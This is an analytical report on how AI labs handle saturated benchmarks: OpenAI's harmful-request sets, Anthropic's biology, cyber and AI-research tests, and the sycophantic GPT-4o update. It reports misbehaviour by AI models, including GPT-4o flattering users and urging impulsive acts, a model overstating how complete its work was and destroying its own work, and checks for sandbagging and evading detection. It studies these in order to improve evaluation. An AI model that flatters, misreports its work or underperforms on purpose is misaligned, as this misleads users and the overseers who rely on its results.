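Many benchmarks were doubtful measures even before they saturated. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, roughly half of benchmarks test abstract qualities, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear, uncontested definition, and only half justify their claim to measure what they should. Akhtar and Reuel say the worst case is when a benchmark with known problems of this kind saturates, because it gives people false confidence that they have answered a question about a model's abilities.

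Schmon, in *Measuring the Ruler*, goes further and argues that researchers can validate a benchmark only for a particular system, because the same score can mean different things for systems with different training histories. One of Schmon's three examples is HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A high score is good evidence of programming skill if the model has seen few similar exercises, but if its developer trained it on thousands of them, the score may show only that it is good at short exercises.

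On this view, a benchmark that was valid for last year's models has to be validated again for this year's. When many models reach top scores, researchers should ask whether the link between the score and the ability still holds before writing a harder test. Schmon proposes that benchmark papers include a short "Validity Transfer Report" stating the assumptions behind that link.

Schmon's argument applies especially to refusal tests, such as the set of harmful requests that OpenAI's models saturated, because developers deliberately train models to refuse such requests. A high score after heavy training can still be meaningful, because training can also teach a model to do the task well. But the argument shows why labs need evidence beyond the score.

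One way to check whether high scores reflect mastery is to repair the test and then try similar tasks in a new setting. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* with CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research. They read transcripts and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that agents could pass by a shortcut, such as copying a result from an existing file. Many of these faults had been hard to find earlier because weaker agents didn't get far enough to reach them. After the repairs, the best agent still scored 100% on 39 tasks, and the next four scored 97.4%. The top agents also scored close to the maximum on 19 tasks drawn mostly from new fields, including physics and engineering. This is fairly good evidence of mastery, although 19 tasks are too few to rule out a modest failure rate.

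On other tests, scores fell from one version to the next. Paul, in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, reports a drop from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, scores fell from 93.9% on the "Verified" version to 77.8% on "Pro", though the models stayed in the same order. Paul concludes that a benchmark can rank models reliably without supporting broader claims about what they can do. The drops are weaker evidence than they look, because designers usually intend a successor to be harder, and a model that has mastered the easier test may still score low on the harder one.

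Rewording the questions avoids that problem because the difficulty should stay the same. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets and asked each question in 24 ways. They changed the wording, the examples in the prompt and the randomness setting, and sometimes added stray characters. On IMDB, an easy test of whether a film review is positive, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time and gave the same answer in all 24 versions for 81% to 94% of the reviews. Errors scattered at random would have produced the same answer in all versions for only 33% to 54%. Across all the datasets, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency.

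This suggests that saturation often reflects mastery. However, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed models, and they made only harmless changes to the prompts rather than trying adversarial attacks, which matter more for safety. The trend also had exceptions. Two OpenAI models with open weights scored one point apart on a reading test, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. Paul found a much bigger difference between two models that both scored 100%, one of which was about 40 times as sensitive to paraphrasing as the other. Before graduating a test, a lab could run a check like this on its own model instead of relying on the average.

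A saturated test can also yield information that its score leaves out. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents with similar accuracy on CORE-Bench still differed in reliability and efficiency. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether models' performance on hard tasks can be predicted using only transcripts of easy tasks they solved correctly. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of transcripts, one from a new model and one from an older model of known ability. Across 16 new models, the prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as good as the average older one. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of the answers, did not do significantly better than that assumption.

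The method was less reliable when a new kind of model appeared. When the researchers applied it to earlier periods, it underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and became common in early 2025. Underestimating a new model would be most serious in tests of dangerous abilities, where Anthropic's models already score near the top of some tests.

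## OpenAI's tests of harmful requests: replacing a set that models had outgrown

OpenAI tests each new model with requests for content that its policies forbid, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes. Another model grades the replies, and the score is the share it does not judge unsafe. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would stop publishing one set of these requests because its models passed almost all of them. It built the replacement largely from cases that its existing models had handled badly. Choosing cases this way makes the test harder but can also make a new model look better than it is.

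### The standard set and the challenge set

In its system card for o1, a reasoning model, OpenAI (2024) reported scores on two sets of harmful requests. On the standard set, the older GPT-4o scored 99% and o1 scored 100%. On a harder "challenge" set, which OpenAI had created to measure further progress, GPT-4o scored 71.3% and o1 scored 92%. Judged by the standard set alone, the two models would have seemed about equally safe.

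The challenge set's overall score soon stopped separating OpenAI's newest models. In April 2025, OpenAI gave o3 and o1 the same overall score of 92% and the smaller o4-mini 90%. But o3 and o1 still differed within some categories:

| Category (scores in %) | Standard, o1 | Standard, o3 | Challenge, o1 | Challenge, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening harassment | 99 | 99 | 90 | 90 |
| Exploitative sexual content | 94 | 98 | 95 | 94 |
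| Sexual content involving minors | 100 | 100 | 90 | 91 |
| Threatening hate speech | 100 | 100 | 91 | 82 |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | 100 | 92 | 91 |
| Violent crime | 100 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Self-harm instructions | 100 | 100 | 85 | 100 |

Both models refused every standard request for self-harm instructions, but o1 failed 15% of the harder ones and o3 failed none.

Some categories were small. The standard set had only 30 prompts about extremist propaganda, so o4-mini's score of 93% meant that it had refused 28. Even a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, by the rule of three.

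The standard set also included benign requests on sensitive subjects, to measure unnecessary refusals. These were far from saturated. In April 2025, o3 answered 84% of them, o4-mini 81% and o1 86%. Four months earlier, the o1 card had reported 93% for o1. OpenAI says it compares new models with the latest versions of older ones, so scores may vary slightly from those published at launch. The seven-point drop is larger than that, and readers can't tell whether the model or the test had changed.

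### Retiring the standard set

In May 2025 OpenAI opened a web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub, where it planned to update safety scores between launches. eWEEK's *OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is 'Making AI Models More Secure'* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it regularly changes its methods because older ones stop showing meaningful differences between models.

Two months later, OpenAI applied this reasoning to the standard set in its card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with a browser and other tools. OpenAI reported scores of 100% in six of the eight categories, and 99.6% and 98.8% in the two about personal data. It wrote that the set "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes" and that it planned to stop publishing the results "in the near future".

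The replacement, called Production Benchmarks, uses conversations that resemble difficult ones from real use. Like the standard set, it covers several languages, but many of its conversations have multiple turns and the harmful request is less obvious. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on both sets for two models that anyone can download. On the standard set, both models generally scored within one or two points of o4-mini. On the Production Benchmarks, they tended to score significantly higher than o4-mini, although the smaller one did worse on violent crime. As with GPT-4o and o1, the harder set showed differences that the standard set did not.

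### How selecting failures can create apparent progress

OpenAI says it built the Production Benchmarks around cases where its existing models were "not yet giving ideal responses". Selecting prompts this way affects the scores of both old and new models.

Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 borderline prompts 10% of the time. In a single run it will fail about 100 of them, and the lab keeps those 100 as a new test. The model scored 0% on these prompts in that run, but it would pass about 90% of them if run again, because each prompt still has only a 10% chance of producing a failure. An identical new model would also score about 90%, so if the lab compares that with the old model's 0%, it will report a large improvement even though the models are identical. The lab can prevent this error by running the old model again on the selected prompts and comparing the new model with that second score.

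Rerunning the models does not make the comparison fair when their failures are consistent. Suppose two models each fail a fixed 100 of the 1,000 prompts every time, and their weaknesses are unrelated, so they share only about 10 failures. On a test made from the first model's failures, the first model will always score 0% and the second about 90%, even though both fail 10% of the full 1,000. To compare them fairly, the lab needs prompts chosen without regard to either model's failures, or equal numbers of failures from each.

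OpenAI's cards do rerun older models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows the results for two new sets of prompts, one about unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and the other about signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3 to improve its responses to people in distress. It tested the updated model on the new sets and also ran the August version on them retrospectively:

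| New set | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The update fixed real weaknesses, and luck in choosing the prompts can't explain much of this improvement. The August version failed 73% of the mental health cases on the rerun. If it failed the prompts only occasionally, as in the first example, it would have passed most of them.

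It is harder to say how much the update improved such conversations in general, because OpenAI chose cases that were difficult for its existing models. The failure rate fell by about 90% on the mental health set and 95% on the emotional reliance set, while OpenAI estimates that the update reduced responses that fall short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. The two measures use different standards, but choosing difficult cases would also make the reduction larger on the test sets. On the 11 older categories, score changes ranged from −0.8 to +12.5 points. The score for threatening harassment, for example, rose from 65.3% to 70.6%, and the score for exploitative sexual content rose from 78.5% to 91%.

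A more extreme example is a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models generated these prompts by trying to break earlier GPT models. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology attacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. OpenAI warns that low scores are expected for the older models because the prompts were aimed at them.

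OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test compares models more fairly because the attacker adapts to each one. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, so at least some of its improvement is real.

### What the new set shows about later models

The table below gives Production Benchmark scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). "Thinking" models are reasoning models, and "Instant" models reply faster. OpenAI ran the tests without the additional filters it uses in its products.

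| Category (scores in %) | 5.2 Thinking | 5.4 Thinking | 5.1 Instant | 5.2 Instant | 5.3 Instant | 5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 97.9 | 97.1 | 92.1 | 95.9 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
| Non-violent crime | 92.3 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 95.7 |
| Harassment | 81.0 | 79.0 | in "hate" | in "hate" | in "hate" | in "hate" |
| Hate | 97.9 | 94.3 | 92.3 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 82.7 |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
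| Self-harm | 95.3 | 98.7 | 83.6 | 93.6 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| Gore (formerly "violence") | 90.9 | 83.1 | 84.4 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 70.3 |
| Sexual content | 96.1 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 80.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 99.1 | 96.6 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.0 |

The failure rates on the Production Benchmarks apply only to hard cases. To check for regressions, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite the last reply in a sample of ordinary conversations. OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of these replies would break its harassment policy, compared with 21% on the Production Benchmarks.

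Scores on the Production Benchmarks can still rise or fall, unlike those on the standard set. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5.2 Thinking in six of nine categories. OpenAI judged the two models to be generally on par, with statistically significant improvements for GPT-5.4 Thinking in non-violent crime and self-harm.

OpenAI used an exact paired McNemar test to mark which changes were statistically significant for GPT-5.5 Instant. The test compares two models on the same prompts and counts only the prompts that one model passed and the other failed. If a new model fails 20 prompts that the old one passed, and passes 8 that the old one failed, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on gore and sexual content. OpenAI still released it, noting that a separate safeguard is intended to keep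 graphic erotic content from reaching users and that OpenAI further restricts sexual content and gore for users it believes may be under 18.

A lab that compares each model only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. The Instant models' score on sexual content involving minors fell with every release, from 92.4% to 81%. The latest fall, of 3.5 points, was not statistically significant, but OpenAI doesn't report a test of the whole 11.4-point decline. A lab could catch such a decline by also comparing each new model with the best earlier one, or by setting a minimum score.

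The mental health tests saturated quickly. The October 2025 version scored above 90% on both new sets. By March 2026, OpenAI had introduced simulated conversations for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It said the simulations were particularly useful where earlier tests had saturated. GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant both scored 100% on the mental health simulations.

GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 98.5% on them, but this may overstate its safety because the score counts individual messages. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have about a 74% chance of containing no unsafe reply (0.985²⁰). The true figure is probably higher because failures are likely to cluster in certain conversations. OpenAI could show the true figure by also publishing the share of conversations with no unsafe reply. Anthropic already scores its long conversations as a whole.

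OpenAI still reported the Production Benchmarks for its GPT-5.6 update in August 2026 and for GPT-6 in September. The measure is now called the "safe completion rate" and covers a model's actions as well as its replies. OpenAI reports that Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol across all its safety evaluations. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, performed about as well as the GPT-5.6 models they replaced. GPT-6 Sol scored lower on extremism and GPT-6 Luna on sexual content involving minors, but neither drop was statistically significant.

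### What the retired set could still do

A saturated refusal set can still be used to check for regressions, and a drop from a near-perfect score is easier to tell from chance than an equal drop from a lower one. Suppose an old and a new model are each tested on the same 1,000 prompts, and treat the two runs as independent. If the score falls from 99.5% to 97%, failures rise from 5 to 30, a difference of more than four standard errors. If it falls by the same 2.5 points from 80% to 77.5%, failures rise from 200 to 225, a difference of 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

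The standard set's prompts are easy, so it could miss a slight weakening of a model's refusals, which would probably affect difficult prompts first and might never affect blunt ones. It is better suited to catching a broad failure, such as a training mistake that makes a model answer plain requests for weapons instructions.

OpenAI had a reasonable case to stop featuring such a saturated set in its cards. But it still publishes image tests that are just as saturated, and they remain informative. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.8 to 1.8 points lower than GPT-5.3 Instant in all four image categories. OpenAI said these regressions had low statistical significance, but outsiders can at least see the pattern and check whether it continues. They can't do this for plain text requests, even though the same model also scored lower in six of the eight Production Benchmark categories.

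Outsiders also lost the standard set's score for unnecessary refusals, which was not saturated. The Production Benchmark tables for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Instant show only how often replies were safe, so a model could improve its score by refusing more. The GPT-6 Astra card addresses this with a chart that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones.

Results on the new set are also harder to track over time. In May 2026, OpenAI merged the harassment category into hate and renamed violence as gore. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable, because its policies, graders and prompts change. Each card therefore compares a few models rather than providing a continuous record.

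It is unclear whether OpenAI still runs the standard set internally. The July 2025 announcement was only about publication. Two months earlier, OpenAI had said the evaluations on its hub were among the things it considered internally when making decisions about safety and deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-6 Astra, when discussing harmful requests, mention the standard set only to explain why OpenAI replaced it.

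OpenAI does recheck some other old failures. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes regression tests of Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, alongside new rounds of automated red teaming.

A developer could disclose this kind of rechecking without publishing a full table of scores. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety checklist for models that anyone can download, with a box for whether the developer tested for safety regressions. For a retired set, the developer could add the number of prompts and the minimum score it required, so outsiders would know how large a decline the check could have caught.

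## Anthropic's tests of dangerous abilities: when a high score settles nothing

OpenAI's retired set of harmful requests could still serve as a regression check, but a saturated test of a dangerous ability can no longer serve its main purpose, which is to show that a model lacks that ability. By September 2026, most of Anthropic's automated tests of biology, hacking and AI research were saturated, and the company was relying more on trials with people and on the judgement of experts and its own staff.

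### The logic of a rule-out test

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. For a rule-out test, the lab chooses tasks that a dangerous model should be able to do and sets a threshold below which it considers the ability absent. A rule-in test has a higher threshold, and reaching it is evidence that the model has the ability. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, and reaching the threshold on one doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

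A high score on a test of one skill doesn't show that a model could cause serious harm, because such harm takes many skills. A model must be able to plan laboratory work to guide someone through making a biological weapon, but it may still fail at another step.

Suppose a model with a dangerous ability would pass a test 98% of the time, and models without the ability pass it 20% of the time. A failure then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by 40 (0.80/0.02). But if models without the ability improve until they pass 95% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.03 (0.98/0.95), so it is almost no evidence that a model is dangerous.

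Low scores can be inconclusive too. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about tests built at Anthropic, Duvenaud pointed out that a few examples are weak evidence that a model can't do something. The same task can be trivial or impossible depending on the set-up. A model can easily mislead a novice who trusts it but would struggle to mislead an expert, and it isn't clear how much expertise a real attack would have to overcome.

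In one of Anthropic's biology tests, a model designs DNA fragments that should assemble into a virus and evade DNA suppliers' screening. Claude Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic isn't confident that this low score reflects the model's real ability, because the automatic grader may reject valid approaches and accept designs that wouldn't work. Anthropic plans to drop the test, although no model has saturated it.

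The same card includes a refusal test, where a small change near the maximum score can still be informative. On single messages about disordered eating, Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply 95.7% of the time, compared with 97.9% for Fable 5. That decline is larger than the margins of error, so it is a reason to look at the replies. A two-point change near the top of an ability test would not show whether the model was dangerous.

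### What Claude Opus 4.6 outgrew

Anthropic's policy at the time set levels of ability that would require stronger safeguards. For AI research, the next level was being able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". For biology, it was giving substantial help to a moderately funded state weapons programme. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had reached neither, but its automated tests contributed little to that judgement:

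| Test | Rule-out threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Set of small AI research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Speeding up low-level code | 100× | 190× |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language (complex tests) | 90% | 65.8% |
| Short computational biology tasks | a lower bound for each of 6 tasks | passed all 6 |

The model also reached a 427× speed-up on the second task when Anthropic ran the model in experimental software. A lab that used only its standard software would have underestimated it by more than half.

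Anthropic uses "saturated" loosely here, to mean that a model has passed or come close to the rule-out threshold, not that the top scores are bunched together. It also said that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its cyber tests, although the model scored only 66% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws in real software. The model scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where a challenge counted as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. A model that solved each challenge one time in ten would score about 96%. Counting this way suits a rule-out test, since attackers can also try again, but it means models reach the maximum score sooner.

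Because the cyber tests were saturated, Anthropic could no longer track progress with its existing benchmarks. This didn't leave a release decision unresolved, since the company's policy had no formal threshold for hacking. Anthropic's testers had already seen abilities that the benchmarks missed, including some they had expected only in later models.

### Trials with people and a staff survey

For biology, Anthropic relied mainly on expert red teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. In one trial, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to plan new biological methods. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had decided beforehand that the result would be worrying only if the difference was significant and some participants fully succeeded. The graders did not broadly agree that any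 plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

In a second trial, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Groups using Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 failures, those using Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6, and those using Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6. Groups with more time had fewer failures, as one would expect, so the extra day could explain why Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful than the older Opus 4.5.

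Anthropic also changed the threshold for this trial. It had previously treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning, and Opus 4.5 had come within about one failure of that. After more analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considers closer to what a person would need in a real laboratory. Opus 4.6's average was above both thresholds, so the change made no difference this time. Still, when a developer loosens a limit as its models approach it, outsiders find it hard to tell whether the aim was to keep the models from crossing it, even if the technical reason is good.

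For AI research, the main evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the software around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Several of the five who thought it likely or already possible had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The card's summary therefore reports that none of the 16 thought the model could do it.

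Checking inconsistent answers is sensible, but Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with the eleven who said no. If some of them had also misread the question, the survey would not have shown it. Correcting errors on only one side pushes the result towards the other. Anthropic also set no threshold for the survey in advance.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) responded "Yikes" to the use of a staff survey and complained of "holistic ad hoc conclusions". In a second post, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but doubted that the same process would reliably reach the right answer for Opus 5.

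Anthropic seems to have shared some of this worry. It called its case for ruling out the AI research threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. The report made the release depend less on the survey being right.

### An influence campaign with simulated targets

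By September 2026, Anthropic's test of online influence campaigns had the same problem. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored close to the maximum of 32 in both scenarios, up from 24 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. Anthropic had introduced this version of the test only in July, with Opus 5.

The new scores fell in the range Anthropic had linked to its upper risk tier for harmful manipulation. A model in that tier can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

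Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The test appeared to be saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between levels of ability near the threshold. Also, Claude models played the targets, and a campaign that works on simulated users may not work on people.

The second reason is the better one. A ceiling hides how far above a certain level a model is, but it gives no reason to think the model is below it. The definition of the upper tier includes whether real people would come to trust the model and whether their beliefs would stay changed, and the simulation can't measure either.

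A lab also has to decide what to assume when a result is inconclusive. Anthropic finds it difficult to say whether its models can significantly help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, so it treats them as if they can and applies the matching safeguards. For influence campaigns, Anthropic says the model has not conclusively crossed the threshold, and that the company is improving its safeguards while building a more realistic test. The fully trained model's refusals lower the immediate risk and are evidence about its safeguards, but they don't show whether it has the ability.

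### Judging AI research without the old tests

Anthropic did not run its old automated AI research tests on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. The policy then in force also set a different threshold, which a model crosses if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. This is a much higher bar than replacing one entry-level researcher.

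Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The most important evidence came from its staff's daily use of the model. Staff found that the model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, failed to verify important claims and ignored key instructions, and that it sometimes destroyed its own work.

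Anthropic also has a new rule-out test, CoBench, built from problems its engineers have solved. The model receives the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at a past date and has to find the cause of a problem. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. It also scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suspects the lower score comes from the test itself, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations.

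The evidence on the speed of progress is harder to check. Anthropic reports that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of that speed, but many of the measures are redacted, and they lag behind events. An index combining many benchmarks puts Mythos 5.1 at 162.0 and Opus 5 at 160.7, which fits the recent trend. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, so it is also compatible with a considerably larger jump.

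METR, an outside evaluation group, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. The model did markedly better than earlier public Claude models at a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, but it remained below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because such work depends more on judgement than on steady feedback from a score. This conclusion is useful support for Anthropic's view, but it is not fully independent, and METR was not checking whether the model had crossed Anthropic's threshold.

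### How far to trust expert judgement

Experts can notice weaknesses that a fixed test would miss. Biology reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 almost never invents citations but occasionally misstates what a paper concluded, an error that only someone who knows the field is likely to catch. Experts can also assess work that takes weeks and has no single right answer, where current models seem weakest.

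Experts don't always agree. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a weapon, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. With panels this small, the choice of experts can decide the result. Experts' impressions are also hard to compare between releases, because the experts, their time limits and their expectations all change.

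Another difficulty is that Anthropic's employees know the model best but have an interest in its release. Their bias may not always favour release, however. When Anthropic surveyed staff about the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, they reported being about four times as productive with it as with no AI. METR suspects this estimate was too high, and overestimating a model's usefulness would make it look closer to the threshold.

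Some of these weaknesses are easy to fix. A lab can set the threshold before it asks the question, give every group the same amount of time, and ask everyone who gave an unclear answer to clarify it. The first biology trial already used independent graders and a threshold set in advance, so Anthropic could do the same for its staff surveys.

### The 2025 prediction and the new cyber tests

In February 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted AI models under control, predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Lawrence Chan of METR expected labs to argue instead that a model couldn't do harm while the labs were watching it closely.

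The prediction was largely right about automated tests. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. By February 2026 most of the automated tests for the next level could no longer clearly rule out the abilities they tested for, either. But in September 2026 Anthropic still argued that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, and its main evidence was red teaming.

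Evaluators have responded by building harder hacking tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) reports that Irregular, a testing lab that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, had released a benchmark of tasks such as running code on a remote machine and reaching a restricted network. David Slater, co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin, told Axios that Armadin's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "useless". Armadin has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells an alternative, but Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about its own tests. Slater wants new tests to measure longer attacks in realistic networks and how much each attack costs.

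Finer scoring also helps, because a pass-or-fail test would hide most of the difference between a model that can only cause crashes and one that nearly succeeds. ExploitBench, which Anthropic used to test Mythos 5.1, gives models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. It divides the work of exploiting each flaw into 16 steps, from triggering a crash to taking full control. Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.8 steps in a single uninterrupted attempt. The test doesn't show which step marks the start of serious danger, so someone still has to choose a threshold.

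### What a saturated ability test can still do

An old ability test can show that the test set-up works. A model that does badly on a new, harder test may lack the ability, or the tools, prompt or grader may be faulty. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough to escape detection. It decided that it had failed to bring out the model's full ability and put little confidence in the result. Using the same software to run an old test that the model should pass would help show which explanation is right. If the model fails that test too, the set-up is probably at fault.

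A saturated test can also reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms to hide an ability. A high earlier score shows that the model could do the task, so a later low score needs an explanation. Anthropic used about 200 tasks to compare versions of Opus 4.6 saved during training. It looked for cases where a fairly poor result for an earlier version (the 30th percentile) beat a fairly good result for a later one (the 70th).

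Eight tasks met this condition. Two were AI research tasks near saturation, on which even the weakest version did well. In three biology or weapons tasks, later versions had refused more often, and the helpful-only version still scored highly. One cyber result came from a quirk in how the model behaved in shorter contexts. Anthropic couldn't fully explain the other two results, though a brief investigation suggested harmless variation.

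This check would miss a model that had hidden an ability from the start, because its scores would show no drop. It would also miss a model that recognised the old tests, passed them and underperformed only on the new ones. Anthropic also had another model look for signs of sandbagging in 1,000 Opus 4.6 transcripts. Anthropic reported no explicit cases, but acknowledged that both methods could miss subtle sandbagging.

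A test that has become too easy for the strongest model may still rule out an ability in a weaker one. Anthropic reported results from several of the same AI research and hacking tests for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, after Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them. If a small model fails such tests, the lab may be able to skip an expensive trial with experts.

If the small model also passes, the lab can argue that this model is no more dangerous than a stronger one the lab has already assessed. Anthropic (2026) argued that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview, and made a similar comparison for Claude Sonnet 5. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used Mythos 5 as the reference for biological and chemical risk. A saturated test can't support such a comparison alone, since two models with top scores may still differ in ability. Any mistake in assessing the stronger model also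 affects the conclusion about the small one, and the assessment of Mythos 5 depended heavily on expert judgement.

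## GPT-4o, Claude Code and Claude Fable 5: what standing tests missed and caught

Fixed tests, staff who try the model out, a small user trial, and complaints after release can each show a lab that an update has made a model worse. These sources sometimes disagree, and the lab has to decide which to believe.

In April 2025, OpenAI's fixed tests and user trials gave good results for a version of GPT-4o that turned out to flatter its users, although some expert testers had doubts. A year later, Anthropic's customers noticed faults in Claude Code that the company's own tests had mostly missed. In June 2026, before Claude Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's standing tests showed signs of a decline in how the model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, so the company had time to respond. The details of all three cases come from the companies' own accounts.

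### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated its personality and helpfulness several times over the following year. One of these updates, released over April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI regarded this as a possible safety problem, particularly for people's mental health.

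By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), describes the training and the review in much more detail.

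OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI had tested such changes separately, and each looked like an improvement. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal probably increased sycophancy further.

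### Why the update passed review

OpenAI's review had four main parts. Fixed tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In-house experts talked to the model at length, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly dealt with harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test and compared it with the old one.

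The fixed tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But one of the A/B test's measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just started training the model on those same ratings. If the model had learned to win approval by agreeing with people, that flaw would have improved its results. The A/B test therefore gave little independent evidence that the replies were good for users.

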